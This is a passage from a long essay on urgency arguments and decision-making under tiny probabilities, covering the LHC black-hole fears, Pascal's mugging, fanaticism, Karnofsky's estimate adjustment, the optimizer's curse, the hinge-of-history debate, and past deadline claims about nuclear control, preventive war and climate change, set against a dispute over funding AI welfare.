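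The case for stopping the collider failed on the remaining assumption, that the threat was credible. The critics had a mechanism, taken from published physics, so their fear was better founded than a fear that dropping a pencil would end the world. Ord and colleagues use the pencil example to answer the objection that their formula would forbid everything, since without a known mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it. But the critics' mechanism could lead to disaster only if several other things were true, and Giddings and Mangano had given good reasons to doubt that they were.

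JWS's comparison therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that huge stakes and a deadline are enough. The collider had both, and they did not justify stopping it. (Some people would reply that stakes this large make up for any probability, however small, which is the problem known as Pascal's mugging.)

The collider comparison supports JWS's objection about tractability much less, because the danger had a very reliable remedy, which was not to run the collider. Wagner and Sancho had little hope of getting CERN to do that, so the effect of acting now was small for them. CERN's own council, however, was almost certain to succeed if it acted. In the terms of the dam example, *V* was enormous and *a* was nearly 1 for the council, yet it was still right to go ahead if *p* was small enough. The case therefore illustrates an urgency argument that lacks a credible threat. JWS needed a different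 example to illustrate the lack of a workable remedy, such as an asteroid that we can see coming but cannot deflect.

### Where AI differs

Physicists could dismiss the collider fears mainly because collisions at higher energies than the LHC's had occurred in nature for billions of years, and planets had survived them. There is no comparable natural record for language models. Both sides of the AI debate therefore lack evidence that could have settled the matter easily, though its absence does not show that AI systems can suffer or that they are dangerous.

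Cosmic rays were reassuring about the collider because their energies exceeded those that worried people. The closest thing to a natural experiment on AI welfare is animals, but they share a biology with us that AI systems lack. For the danger that AI might pose to people, the closest thing is the record of earlier AI systems, which is a poor guide to systems with new capabilities.

Physicists also had a theory of black hole evaporation, and almost all of them expected it to happen, though they disagreed about the details. No theory of consciousness has that much support, and the experts described in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* had not ruled out AI welfare as particle physicists thought they had ruled out dangerous black holes. JWS treats the two "mights" alike, although the one about black holes came from a few outsiders whom nearly every specialist contradicted.

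This changes which part of the formula matters. For the LHC, the reported risk was so small that the chance of a flawed argument could swamp it. Nobody has an argument that puts the chance of conscious AI at one in a billion, so there is no tiny figure to correct. The difficulty is finding any figure that people with different views of the mind would accept. A sceptic who offers a tiny one should expect the questions that Ord and colleagues put to CERN. The argument that machines cannot feel may also be flawed, and philosophers have found it much harder to test than physicists found theirs.

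The choice is also different. CERN could leave its one machine off, but many companies build AI systems and no single switch turns them all off, so someone who was sure of the danger would still have to work out what to do about it. Johnson named "artificially intelligent machines" among the technologies that might bring a real doomsday case to court. A judge hearing such a case would have to decide whom to restrain and from doing what, which was an easy question in the black hole case.

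AI welfare may therefore have a more credible problem than the collider did and a less reliable remedy.

### Judging 2008 from today

The Earth's survival so far may not prove the critics wrong. In August 2008 John Ellis, who worked on CERN's review, told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to start the collider, since within weeks everyone would know that the review had been right. Johnson objected that a few weeks without incident would prove nothing, because a black hole could grow unnoticed for a very long time.

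Johnson was right about the weeks. The years since do count against Rössler, because the LHC has been running close to full energy since 2015 and his five years are long over. But those years are almost no evidence against a black hole that would need tens of thousands of years to consume the planet. We still depend on the white dwarfs to rule that out, and they were as good a reason for confidence in 2008 as they are now. Tegmark and Bostrom also pointed out that if RHIC had quickly destroyed the Earth, nobody would have survived to confirm that the critics were right.

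It is fairer to judge people by what they could have known at the time. Before Giddings and Mangano published in June 2008, the public case for safety rested on black hole evaporation, which nobody had observed, and on a cosmic-ray argument with a gap in it, so it was reasonable to ask for something better in 2007. People who still wanted a court to stop the collider in September 2008 needed to explain what was wrong with the new argument, which Plaga tried to do but most of the others did not.

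The doubts did justify doing something. Giddings took up the question because his earlier paper on making black holes at colliders had worried so many people. He and Mangano spent several months on it, an effort much closer in size to Derek's small core group than to 5% of a movement's money.

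## Very small probabilities and enormous stakes

A critic of the collider could have accepted every calculation about white dwarfs and still objected, because even a one in a trillion chance may seem too high if the machine might destroy everyone alive and all their descendants. Anyone with thin evidence can argue the same way, because the test of whether *pVa* exceeds *c* puts no limit on *V*. In the dam example, with *a* at 0.01 and *p* at one in a trillion, the campaign does more good than the clinic once more than 10¹⁶ years of healthy life are at stake, and Stein-Perlman's figure of 10⁶⁰ happy lives is far above that threshold.

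### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything they might give up by believing. Critics of this argument, Pascal's wager, often attribute its problems to the infinite reward. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar problem with finite stakes and named it Pascal's mugging.

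Bostrom (2009) turned this problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a reward the next day. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). So the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

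Pascal is more careful earlier in the dialogue, where he gives the mugger perhaps a one in a thousand chance of coming back with ten times the money, but a much lower chance of coming back with two thousand times as much. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) similarly argues that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. If the chance falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no promise is large enough. This is convincing when the mugger promises money, since he has to get the 20,000 livres from somewhere, but less convincing when he promises magic. Once Pascal allows some chance that the mugger can do anything at all, it is hard to see why a thousand times as many days of life should be a thousand times less likely.

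In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals not to magic but only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. His argument is much closer to a real urgency argument, because sensible people think that the future may be enormous.

### The same argument for opposite causes

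Suppose a second man in the alley offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days if he *keeps* his wallet. If Pascal finds the two men equally unlikely to deliver, their offers cancel out and he may as well keep his money. Critics of Pascal's wager make the same point about rival gods, since one god might reward belief and another might reward honest doubt.

But the offers cancel only if the two men are almost equally likely to deliver. If one is more than 1% likelier to deliver than the other, the difference is worth more than the wallet, and a larger promise would require a closer match. Pascal can't compare two such chances to within 1%, so the second offer shows that he has no idea which man to obey, not that he should keep the wallet.

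JWS had this kind of difficulty in mind when complaining that people can invoke precaution against almost any hypothetical danger. One campaigner might warn that unless governments give AI systems rights this decade, 10⁶⁰ digital minds may suffer. Another might warn that if governments give them rights this decade, machines that feel nothing may end up with the resources that would have supported 10⁶⁰ happy lives. Both can say that the chance to act is passing and that nobody can rule their story out. A donor who responds to every such "might" would fund both campaigns, and each would spend the money undoing the other's work. To choose between them, she needs evidence about which danger is more likely and which campaign would help, because the stakes are equally large on both sides.

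### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers accept that a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero. They call this view fanaticism, usually without meaning it as an insult. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000. She can spend it on bednets and certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. On this view the research is better even if the odds against success are 10¹⁰⁰ to one, and an enormous but finite number of lives would also be enough.

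Wilkinson admits this sounds wrong to him too, but he distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was one in a hundred or one in a million.

He also gives arguments for fanaticism. The simplest comes from the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Giving up another millionth of that probability for a vastly larger number of lives seems better still. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to refuse one of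 the trades and say that no number of extra lives could make up for losing a millionth of the remaining chance.

One way to refuse the gamble is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra lives count for less as the total approaches it. But then whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how close the total already is to the ceiling, and the total includes everyone who has ever lived. The donor might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before she could decide between bednets and research. Another way is to say that below some probability no prize is large enough. But then there are two almost identical probabilities where a trivial good at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical good at the lower one. Wilkinson thinks both implications are harder to believe than fanaticism.

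He is right that rejecting fanaticism has awkward consequences. But he concedes that some people will find it easier to refuse one of Beckstead's trades than to accept the last gamble, and his other arguments may not do much to persuade them either. Even a fanatic has no reason to fund a particular cause until somebody shows that doing so improves the odds.

### Where to draw the line

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people should ignore very small probabilities. As Wilkinson explains it, the argument starts from a common defence of expected value, that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly get close to the average result. Monton replies that we only live once, so a person who accepts every gamble with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of paying off will almost certainly die without winning any.

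Wilkinson thinks this is reasonable advice about one's own life but less so about morality, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people. If they all take good gambles, some of the gambles will pay off. Most seat belts never save anyone, for example, but when millions of drivers wear them, they prevent many deaths. This reasoning fails for positronium, because if the universe has the wrong structure for that kind of computing, a million donors will achieve no more than one. In many urgent causes with astronomical stakes, all the supporters likewise depend on the same few assumptions, so Monton's objection still has force against those causes.

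Monton's view needs a cut-off, and a good one is hard to find. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in ten thousand, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. By that standard, a government could ignore a one in twenty thousand chance that a dam will collapse and kill a million people, although the expected loss is 50 lives. A cut-off of one in 10¹⁵ would let us ignore Bostrom's mugger but not a slightly more plausible one.

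People can also avoid any cut-off by describing one danger as many less likely ones. A dam with a one in a thousand chance of failing might have ten thousand possible faults, each with a one in ten million chance of bringing it down. An engineer who ignored each fault would ignore the whole danger. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who excludes improbable outcomes becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. The engineer would have no reason to make the dam safer once its chance of failing fell below Buffon's line.

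The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a margin below which people may ignore a probability, because nobody has time to work out exact figures for everything. Wilkinson answers that if every rule needs a margin of error, so does the rule about the margin, and people could repeat this step to excuse themselves from considering anything. A rough cut-off is still a harmless way to save time, provided that people drop it when someone brings evidence.

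### Adjusting weak estimates

Fanatics and their critics disagree about how to choose once the probabilities are settled. A donor can often avoid that problem by first asking whether to believe an estimate of enormous value. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argued that people should combine a rough estimate with a prior, meaning what they had reason to expect before they saw the estimate.

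One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. It scores each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70. The first beer may be better, but it ranks lower because three reviews are weak evidence.

Karnofsky applied the same idea to charities. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each one is. With a prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula is simple:

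> adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

Here "error" is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. For a charity with an estimate of 100 and an error of 10, the adjusted estimate is 100 ÷ 101, or about 1. For a second charity with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5, it is 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6. The second charity is the better choice, although the first charity's original estimate was fifty times as high.

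Karnofsky supposed that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim. If so, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so promising more makes the mugger's offer worth less. But this depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, a claim of 200 would be worth about 2 and would beat the modest charity.

The result also depends on the prior. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that anything is worth more than 10 is below one in 10²³, which almost rules out extraordinary opportunities before anyone has looked for them. Toby Ord objected in a comment that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for the mugger. He wrote that the log-normal isn't quite right for health programmes in poor countries either, because some of them do harm, while others save almost as much money as they cost and so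 do enormous good for each pound.

A prior with fatter tails makes large values more likely. The standard Cauchy distribution is an extreme example, though not one Ord proposed. Half of its values lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 300 is above 100.

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 98 |
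| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, the estimate of 100 with an error of 10 hardly changes, and that charity becomes by far the better choice. The mugger's offer is worth a little under 1 however much he promises, provided the error grows with the promise. Exaggerating no longer lowers the offer's value, and with even fatter tails it would raise it.

So Karnofsky's method helps only as far as we know how common enormous opportunities are. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much this matters even for health charities. He took an estimate of $100 for each life saved and assumed it came from the best 5% of charities of its kind. If most such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten at most, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of ten thousand, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. Nobody has a comparable range for attempts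 to influence the far future.

Karnofsky admitted that he could not formally justify a particular prior and relied partly on intuition, though he knew this could become an excuse for believing what one likes. One of his rules of thumb was "The more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require". JWS made a similar argument about $49 million.

Ord also pointed out that this is an objection only to mistaking a raw estimate for an expected value, not to maximising expected value. A fanatic who adjusted every estimate as Karnofsky recommends would still have to give up the wallet if the adjusted figure was high enough.

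### The best of many guesses

Comparing many causes creates a further bias. Suppose a donor is considering three charities that all achieve nothing. Her estimates are right on average, but each has an error with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the charity with the highest estimate, which will be 0.85 on average. With ten useless charities, the highest estimate averages 1.54. People who always choose the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

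The effect is smaller when the options truly differ in value, but it does not disappear quickly. If the three charities are worth −1, 0 and 1, the donor picks the best one 73% of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler first reported this figure as 0.22, then corrected it (Smith and Winkler 2007) because of a mistake in their simulation.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, explains that the option that looks best may still be the best choice, even though it is a mistake to believe the estimate of how good it is. But when some estimates are much noisier than others, people can easily choose the wrong option. Suppose the donor can also give to a bednet charity that she knows is worth exactly 1. If she compares it with the ten useless charities and chooses the highest estimate, she will pass over the bednets about 82% of the time. Causes with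 astronomical stakes usually have the noisiest estimates, so someone who looks through enough of them will probably find one that seems to beat any well-tested charity.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, much as Karnofsky did. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, points out the difficulty of finding the probabilities this requires. A donor who lacks them can still ask how many causes an advocate considered before choosing this one, and should discount the estimate more if the answer is thirty than if it is two.

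### Small chances that people can measure

A small probability is not suspect in itself, and it can be worth acting on. The old smallpox vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. Doctors knew this because they had vaccinated millions of people and counted the deaths. In 1972 the United States stopped vaccinating children routinely, because the disease had become so rare there that the vaccine was the greater danger.

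EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes a similar comparison with voting. One vote very rarely decides a national election, but past results give a rough idea of how often elections are that close. The voter also knows that her vote can't make her candidate lose.

Pascal knew neither of these things about the mugger. He made up the figure of one in 10 quadrillion. Had he said one in 10²⁰ instead, the offer's expected value would have been a hundredth of a day, and he would have kept his wallet. He had no evidence about which figure was closer to the truth. If all we know about a probability is that it isn't zero, the decision depends on which number we happen to choose.

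Many real dangers lie between the vaccine and the mugger. For example, no astronomer has watched a large asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists can estimate how often it happens by counting asteroids and dating craters. The chance that AI systems will matter morally need not be tiny, and many experts call it a realistic possibility. But the effect of one grant on 10⁶⁰ future lives may be tiny, and nobody has measured it.

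## Whether the present is unusual, and how earlier last-chance claims turned out

Some people would reply that a grant made today has an unusually good chance of affecting all those future lives, because we live at an exceptional moment. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known claim of this kind, writing in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history". He thought people would soon have far greater powers to change themselves and their surroundings, and that if they used these powers wisely for a few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy.

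Parfit said very little to support his claim that we live at the hinge of history. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, looked for arguments on both sides in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) and concluded that the claim is probably false.

MacAskill describes two views of history that could support Parfit's claim. In the first, named after the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils", people have learned how to destroy themselves but have not yet become wise enough, or spread far enough, to be safe. In the second, someone will soon build a technology, most likely superhuman AI, that lets whoever controls it lock in their values permanently. MacAskill adds, as Trammell does with his example of rays from space, that a high risk of extinction affects what people should do now only if they can reduce it.

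To make the claim precise, he defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at that time instead of investing it. This depends on the good people could do, so someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had enormous influence even if they never used it. It also depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer whose choices would settle humanity's future, but who had no way of knowing this, had very little influence in MacAskill's sense. He chose this definition because it bears on whether to give now or, as patient philanthropists prefer, later.

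In his version of Parfit's claim, we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

### The case against the hinge

MacAskill first argues that, before looking at any evidence, you should think of yourself as a random pick from everyone who ever lives. In the same way, the chance that a random Scot is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million.

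Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. If someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up, the order you see had almost no chance of coming up, but you should still believe that it did. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the apparent discovery that we live at the hinge of history is like the perfect order, because bad reasoning is a more likely explanation for it. People find it easier to see the importance of what is happening around them than of what will happen in the year 5000. People who want more done about extinction, as he does, also have a motive for believing that the risk is high.

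To raise a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten, the evidence has to be about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about three for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. The arguments that we live at the hinge of history are informal and concern events that have not happened yet, and he doubts they can be several million times stronger than such a trial.

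MacAskill also argues that as knowledge has grown, the same resources have been able to do more good. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, and regarded slavery and torture as normal. Such a person could have done little for the distant future and would probably have tried to do the wrong things. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter. MacAskill expects this trend to continue, so people in the future should be more influential than we are, and some of them may conclude that our best efforts did harm.

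### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in at least two ways. First, all of humanity lives on one planet. One disaster could therefore reach everybody, and any sum of money is a larger share of the total than it would be in a civilisation spread across the stars. People can also communicate almost instantly with nearly anyone, whereas a message to the nearest other star takes about four years. Second, the world economy is growing by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last. He calculates that growth of even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on how people handle a few inventions, those inventions are more likely to arrive when people are inventing quickly.

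These facts make a large difference to the first argument. Suppose the million most influential people all live before humanity settles other stars, and a trillion people will have lived by then. Someone who knows she lives on the only inhabited planet should put her chance of being among those million at one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than before. MacAskill agrees that we should greatly change the starting probability because we live on one planet.

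But he points out that humanity may stay on one planet for thousands of years, and that fast growth could continue for some time. Both points suggest that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, not that they are alive today. Fast change also makes it harder to help the distant future, because long-term plans are more likely to fail when nobody can predict the next technology.

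### Mogensen's reply

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is different from Parfit's. Parfit thought the coming centuries were decisive because humanity might not survive them. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and fill the galaxy. If we knew that version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, because it implies that extinction won't happen.

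Mogensen suggests saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. That changes the calculation. Let *N* be the number of people who have yet to live out their lives, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential of them is then:

> the average of (1 ÷ *N*), not 1 ÷ (the average of *N*)

The two can differ greatly. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. In that case *N* is 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × (1 ÷ 7,700), or about one in 77,000, however many people there will be if humanity survives. That is about 13 trillion times higher than one in a million trillion. The evidence would then have to raise the odds by a factor of about 8,600 to reach a probability of one in ten, which is demanding but no longer absurd.

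This is a good answer to MacAskill's calculation, but it supports acting now less than it seems to. The increase comes entirely from futures in which hardly anyone lives after us to spend what we save. Waiting is worth less in those futures, just as it was in the dam example when the list was likely to close, but we would still need to find something that makes extinction less likely.

Mogensen finds MacAskill's trend harder to interpret. MacAskill says we should use our own probabilities to judge how much good people in the past could do, but then lowers his estimate because of their ignorance. Mogensen thinks we can fix this by asking how much good they would have done if they had tried to do the most good, given what they believed.

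The line between spending and investing is a bigger problem. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. If investment meant anything done for the sake of the distant future, all work on the distant future would be investment, leaving nothing to argue about. Mogensen also thinks MacAskill compares the wrong things, because we have to choose between spending and investing *today*. If both have become more valuable at the same rate since 1600, the trend gives us no reason to prefer either.

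MacAskill could reply to this last point that an investment's value depends on what people will achieve when they spend it. If a pound will do twice as much good in fifty years, and earns interest until then, spending it now can be better only if there is more than an even chance that the fund will be lost or nobody will be left to use it. So the trend does favour saving, provided it continues and the money isn't lost.

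### How much an urgency argument needs

Few urgency arguments depend on the outcome of this debate. The villagers who want to save their wood have reason to fund the ecologist's report now if it will do more good before the ruling than after it, and more good than the £2,000 would do elsewhere. They don't also need to believe that they are among the most influential people in history. And even if we do live at the hinge of history, a particular grant may achieve nothing.

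MacAskill considers the reply that it is enough to live at *an* enormously influential time. He answers that if a later time will be even more influential, altruists should save their resources for it. This is reasonable advice about money, but some resources can't be saved. For example, a botanist who has a free afternoon to give evidence at the inquiry can't keep that time for a later century.

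Greg Lewis, one of MacAskill's readers, argued that we need to compare our time only with times we can pass resources to. MacAskill accepts this and considers a weaker claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. He finds that unlikely too, because the people of the next few centuries will probably also live on one planet with a fast-growing economy. But even the weaker claim is far stronger than most campaigners need, because they are often comparing only this year with next year, and for one cause.

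The debate about the hinge of history matters more to someone dividing a fortune, or a movement's efforts, between the present and the distant future. JWS and Derek were arguing about a narrower question, whether AI welfare should get $49 million, and they could have agreed about the hinge of history without settling it.

### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill has since moved a long way towards Parfit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how disruptive this would be, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, so that Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, wrote that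 the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

Technology would speed up in this way but people would not, so they would have little time to deliberate or learn from mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave some of the resulting problems to superhuman AI, if it is safe, but they expect other problems to arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, also have to come early.

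In an interview with 80,000 Hours about this work, MacAskill explained why his view had changed. His old argument relied on broad patterns, such as the steady pace of technological progress over the past century and the small chance that any one period is special. He had since informally compared such reasoning with forecasts by people who studied how a particular process worked, and thought those forecasts had done better. In early 2020, for instance, anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better. Investment was taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, did not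 share many of his new views.

His conclusion has changed more than his reasoning. In 2020 he already thought rapid technological progress was the strongest argument that we live at an influential time, but he had no reason to single out the next few years. He now thinks AI provides one, though he doesn't claim to have found a mistake in the old calculation.

He also has not concluded that a nearer date for advanced AI always makes work more valuable. In January 2026, he and Mia Taylor, writing for Forethought, distinguished the chance that advanced AI arrives by a given date from how much people could achieve if it did. The articles listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page have also become more practical. They include one on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion and another on concrete projects.

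### The atomic bomb

Nobody can yet check whether MacAskill is right about the next decade, but people have made many smaller claims about last chances, and the deadlines for some of them have passed. In those cases, we can ask whether the chance really ended and whether people could have done anything with it.

In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Several scientists who had worked on it warned that the world had a short time to agree on controls before other countries built their own. In March 1946 a committee advising the American government proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. If a country seized a plant, other countries would at least have some warning.

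Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto, and America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned, and America's destroyed, before any inspection system was in place. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons.

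So the people who said that the chance would soon pass were right, and if anything too optimistic, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. But nobody had a plan that both governments would accept. The Americans would not disarm before inspections began, and Stalin would neither open his country to inspectors nor give up his bomb. In terms of the dam example, *w* was close to 1 and *a* was close to 0. Henry Stimson, who had just run the War Department, had wanted a direct and private approach to Moscow in 1945. That may have had a better chance, but we can't find out.

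It was also a last chance only for the most ambitious aim, stopping a second country from getting the bomb. Governments later agreed to limit nuclear tests (1963) and the spread of nuclear weapons (1968), and international inspectors now visit nuclear plants in most of the world. The people who designed these measures could draw on some of the thinking from 1946.

### "Better now than later"

Leaders who think a rival is growing stronger sometimes argue that they should fight while they can still win. MacAskill quotes an early example from Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in the third century BC. Li Si urged the king to conquer the other Chinese states before they could recover and join forces. "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages," he said, warning that if the king let it slip, nobody would ever be able to unite the states.

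The king took Li Si's advice and won, so we can't tell whether he would have lost the chance by waiting. But Li Si was wrong to think that the chance to unite China would never come again. Qin rule collapsed within about fifteen years of the final conquest, another dynasty soon reunited the country, and other rulers have reunited it several times since.

Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, made a similar case in the spring of 1914. He told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had some chance of winning. Russia's army and railways were growing quickly, so Moltke was probably right that Germany's chances were getting worse. But he couldn't infer from this whether Germany would win in 1914, or whether Russia would attack in 1917. Germany lost the war he wanted, and about two million of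 its soldiers died in it.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) whether states jump through such windows. They don't always do so. Germany had a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but did not take it.

The United States also let an opportunity pass. While it was the only country with the bomb, Bertrand Russell wanted it to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, under threat of war if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have asked why America should bomb the Russians tomorrow rather than today, or at five o'clock rather than at one.

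The window was real here too, since within about fifteen years Soviet missiles could reach American cities. But von Neumann's question persuades only someone who already accepts that America is going to bomb the Russians. Most arguments for preventive war likewise depend on the assumption that the war will come anyway, which leaves only its timing to discuss. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without fighting that war. Luck may have had a lot to do with it, and the Cuban Missile Crisis could have ended differently, but the war was not certain, and starting it early would have made it certain. In both Moltke's case and von Neumann's, the greatest danger was that the act they recommended would do enormous harm, which corresponds to a negative *a* in the dam example.

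### Ten years to save the climate

In June 1989 Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme, told the Associated Press that governments had a "10-year window of opportunity" to solve the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control (Spielmann 1989, *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked*). He said rising seas could wipe out entire nations if governments had not reversed the warming by 2000.

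People who reject climate science still quote this as a prediction that countries would be under water by 2000. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) explains that 2000 was actually Brown's deadline for acting, and the floods were to come later. But the deadline had little evidence behind it. Brown was not a climate scientist, and the studies the article cited did not mention a ten-year period. Scientists' projections held up better. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, projected that under high emissions the sea would rise by 0.66 metres by 2100. In 2013 it projected 0.74 metres.

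It is hard to say whether Brown's window was real, because climate damage increases gradually. A few weeks before his interview, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Greenhouse’ Peril Stressed* described a UN report which found that it was already too late to halt all the effects of warming. The UN experts still wanted governments to slow the warming, and they were right, since every tonne of fossil fuel left in the ground makes the outcome a little better. Governments have since lost the chance to keep warming below one degree, which they still had in 1989, but nothing happened in 2000 that made further effort pointless.

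Brown's ten years were also too short for the job. Multinational Monitor (1989) quoted a commentator, Haas, who thought dealing with greenhouse gases would require "a fundamental transformation of modern industrial life". No government could have finished that by 2000, though many could have started by building fewer coal plants and wasting less energy. After the delay, a given effort achieves less in some ways and more in others. The problem is much larger, because more than half of all the carbon dioxide ever produced from fossil fuels has come since 1990, but solar panels have become more than 90% cheaper.

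Another deadline appeared in October 2018, when newspapers reported that the world had twelve years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces where the number came from. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators turned this into a temperature limit, and scientists turned the limit into a budget of carbon dioxide that people could still emit. Researchers then worked out how long it would take to reach the limit at the current rate of warming, which the IPCC put at between 12 and 34 years for 1.5 degrees. The lower figure became the deadline, and many people thought action after that date would be too late.

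The date also depends on emissions. The countdown slows if emissions fall and stops if they reach zero, and removing carbon dioxide from the air would reverse it. Asayama and colleagues worry that governments will find easier ways to gain time, such as temporarily exceeding the temperature limit, or reflecting sunlight to cool the planet while carbon dioxide keeps building up. They call the cliff edge "illusory" and fear that people will stop trusting climate scientists when the date passes without a catastrophe.

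Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, found these arguments rather conservative, and objected that climate negotiations and protest movements are all built around a temperature target. He has a point, because a government that knows the target but has no dates cannot tell how fast to cut emissions. Similarly, it is sensible for a couple to plan to pay off their mortgage by the time they retire, even though missing that date by a year would not ruin them. But it is a mistake to present a planning date as the last day on which anything can help.

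Seven well-known figures in climate policy set a better deadline in 2017. They wrote in *Nature* that if emissions were still rising or level after 2020, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become almost unattainable. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited their essay as the deadline arrived. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and then rose to new records, and 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial levels. The seven have been roughly right about the stricter of the two Paris goals. Unlike Brown, they named a target that people could miss and a mechanism, which was a carbon budget that was running out.

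### Why the record is hard to score

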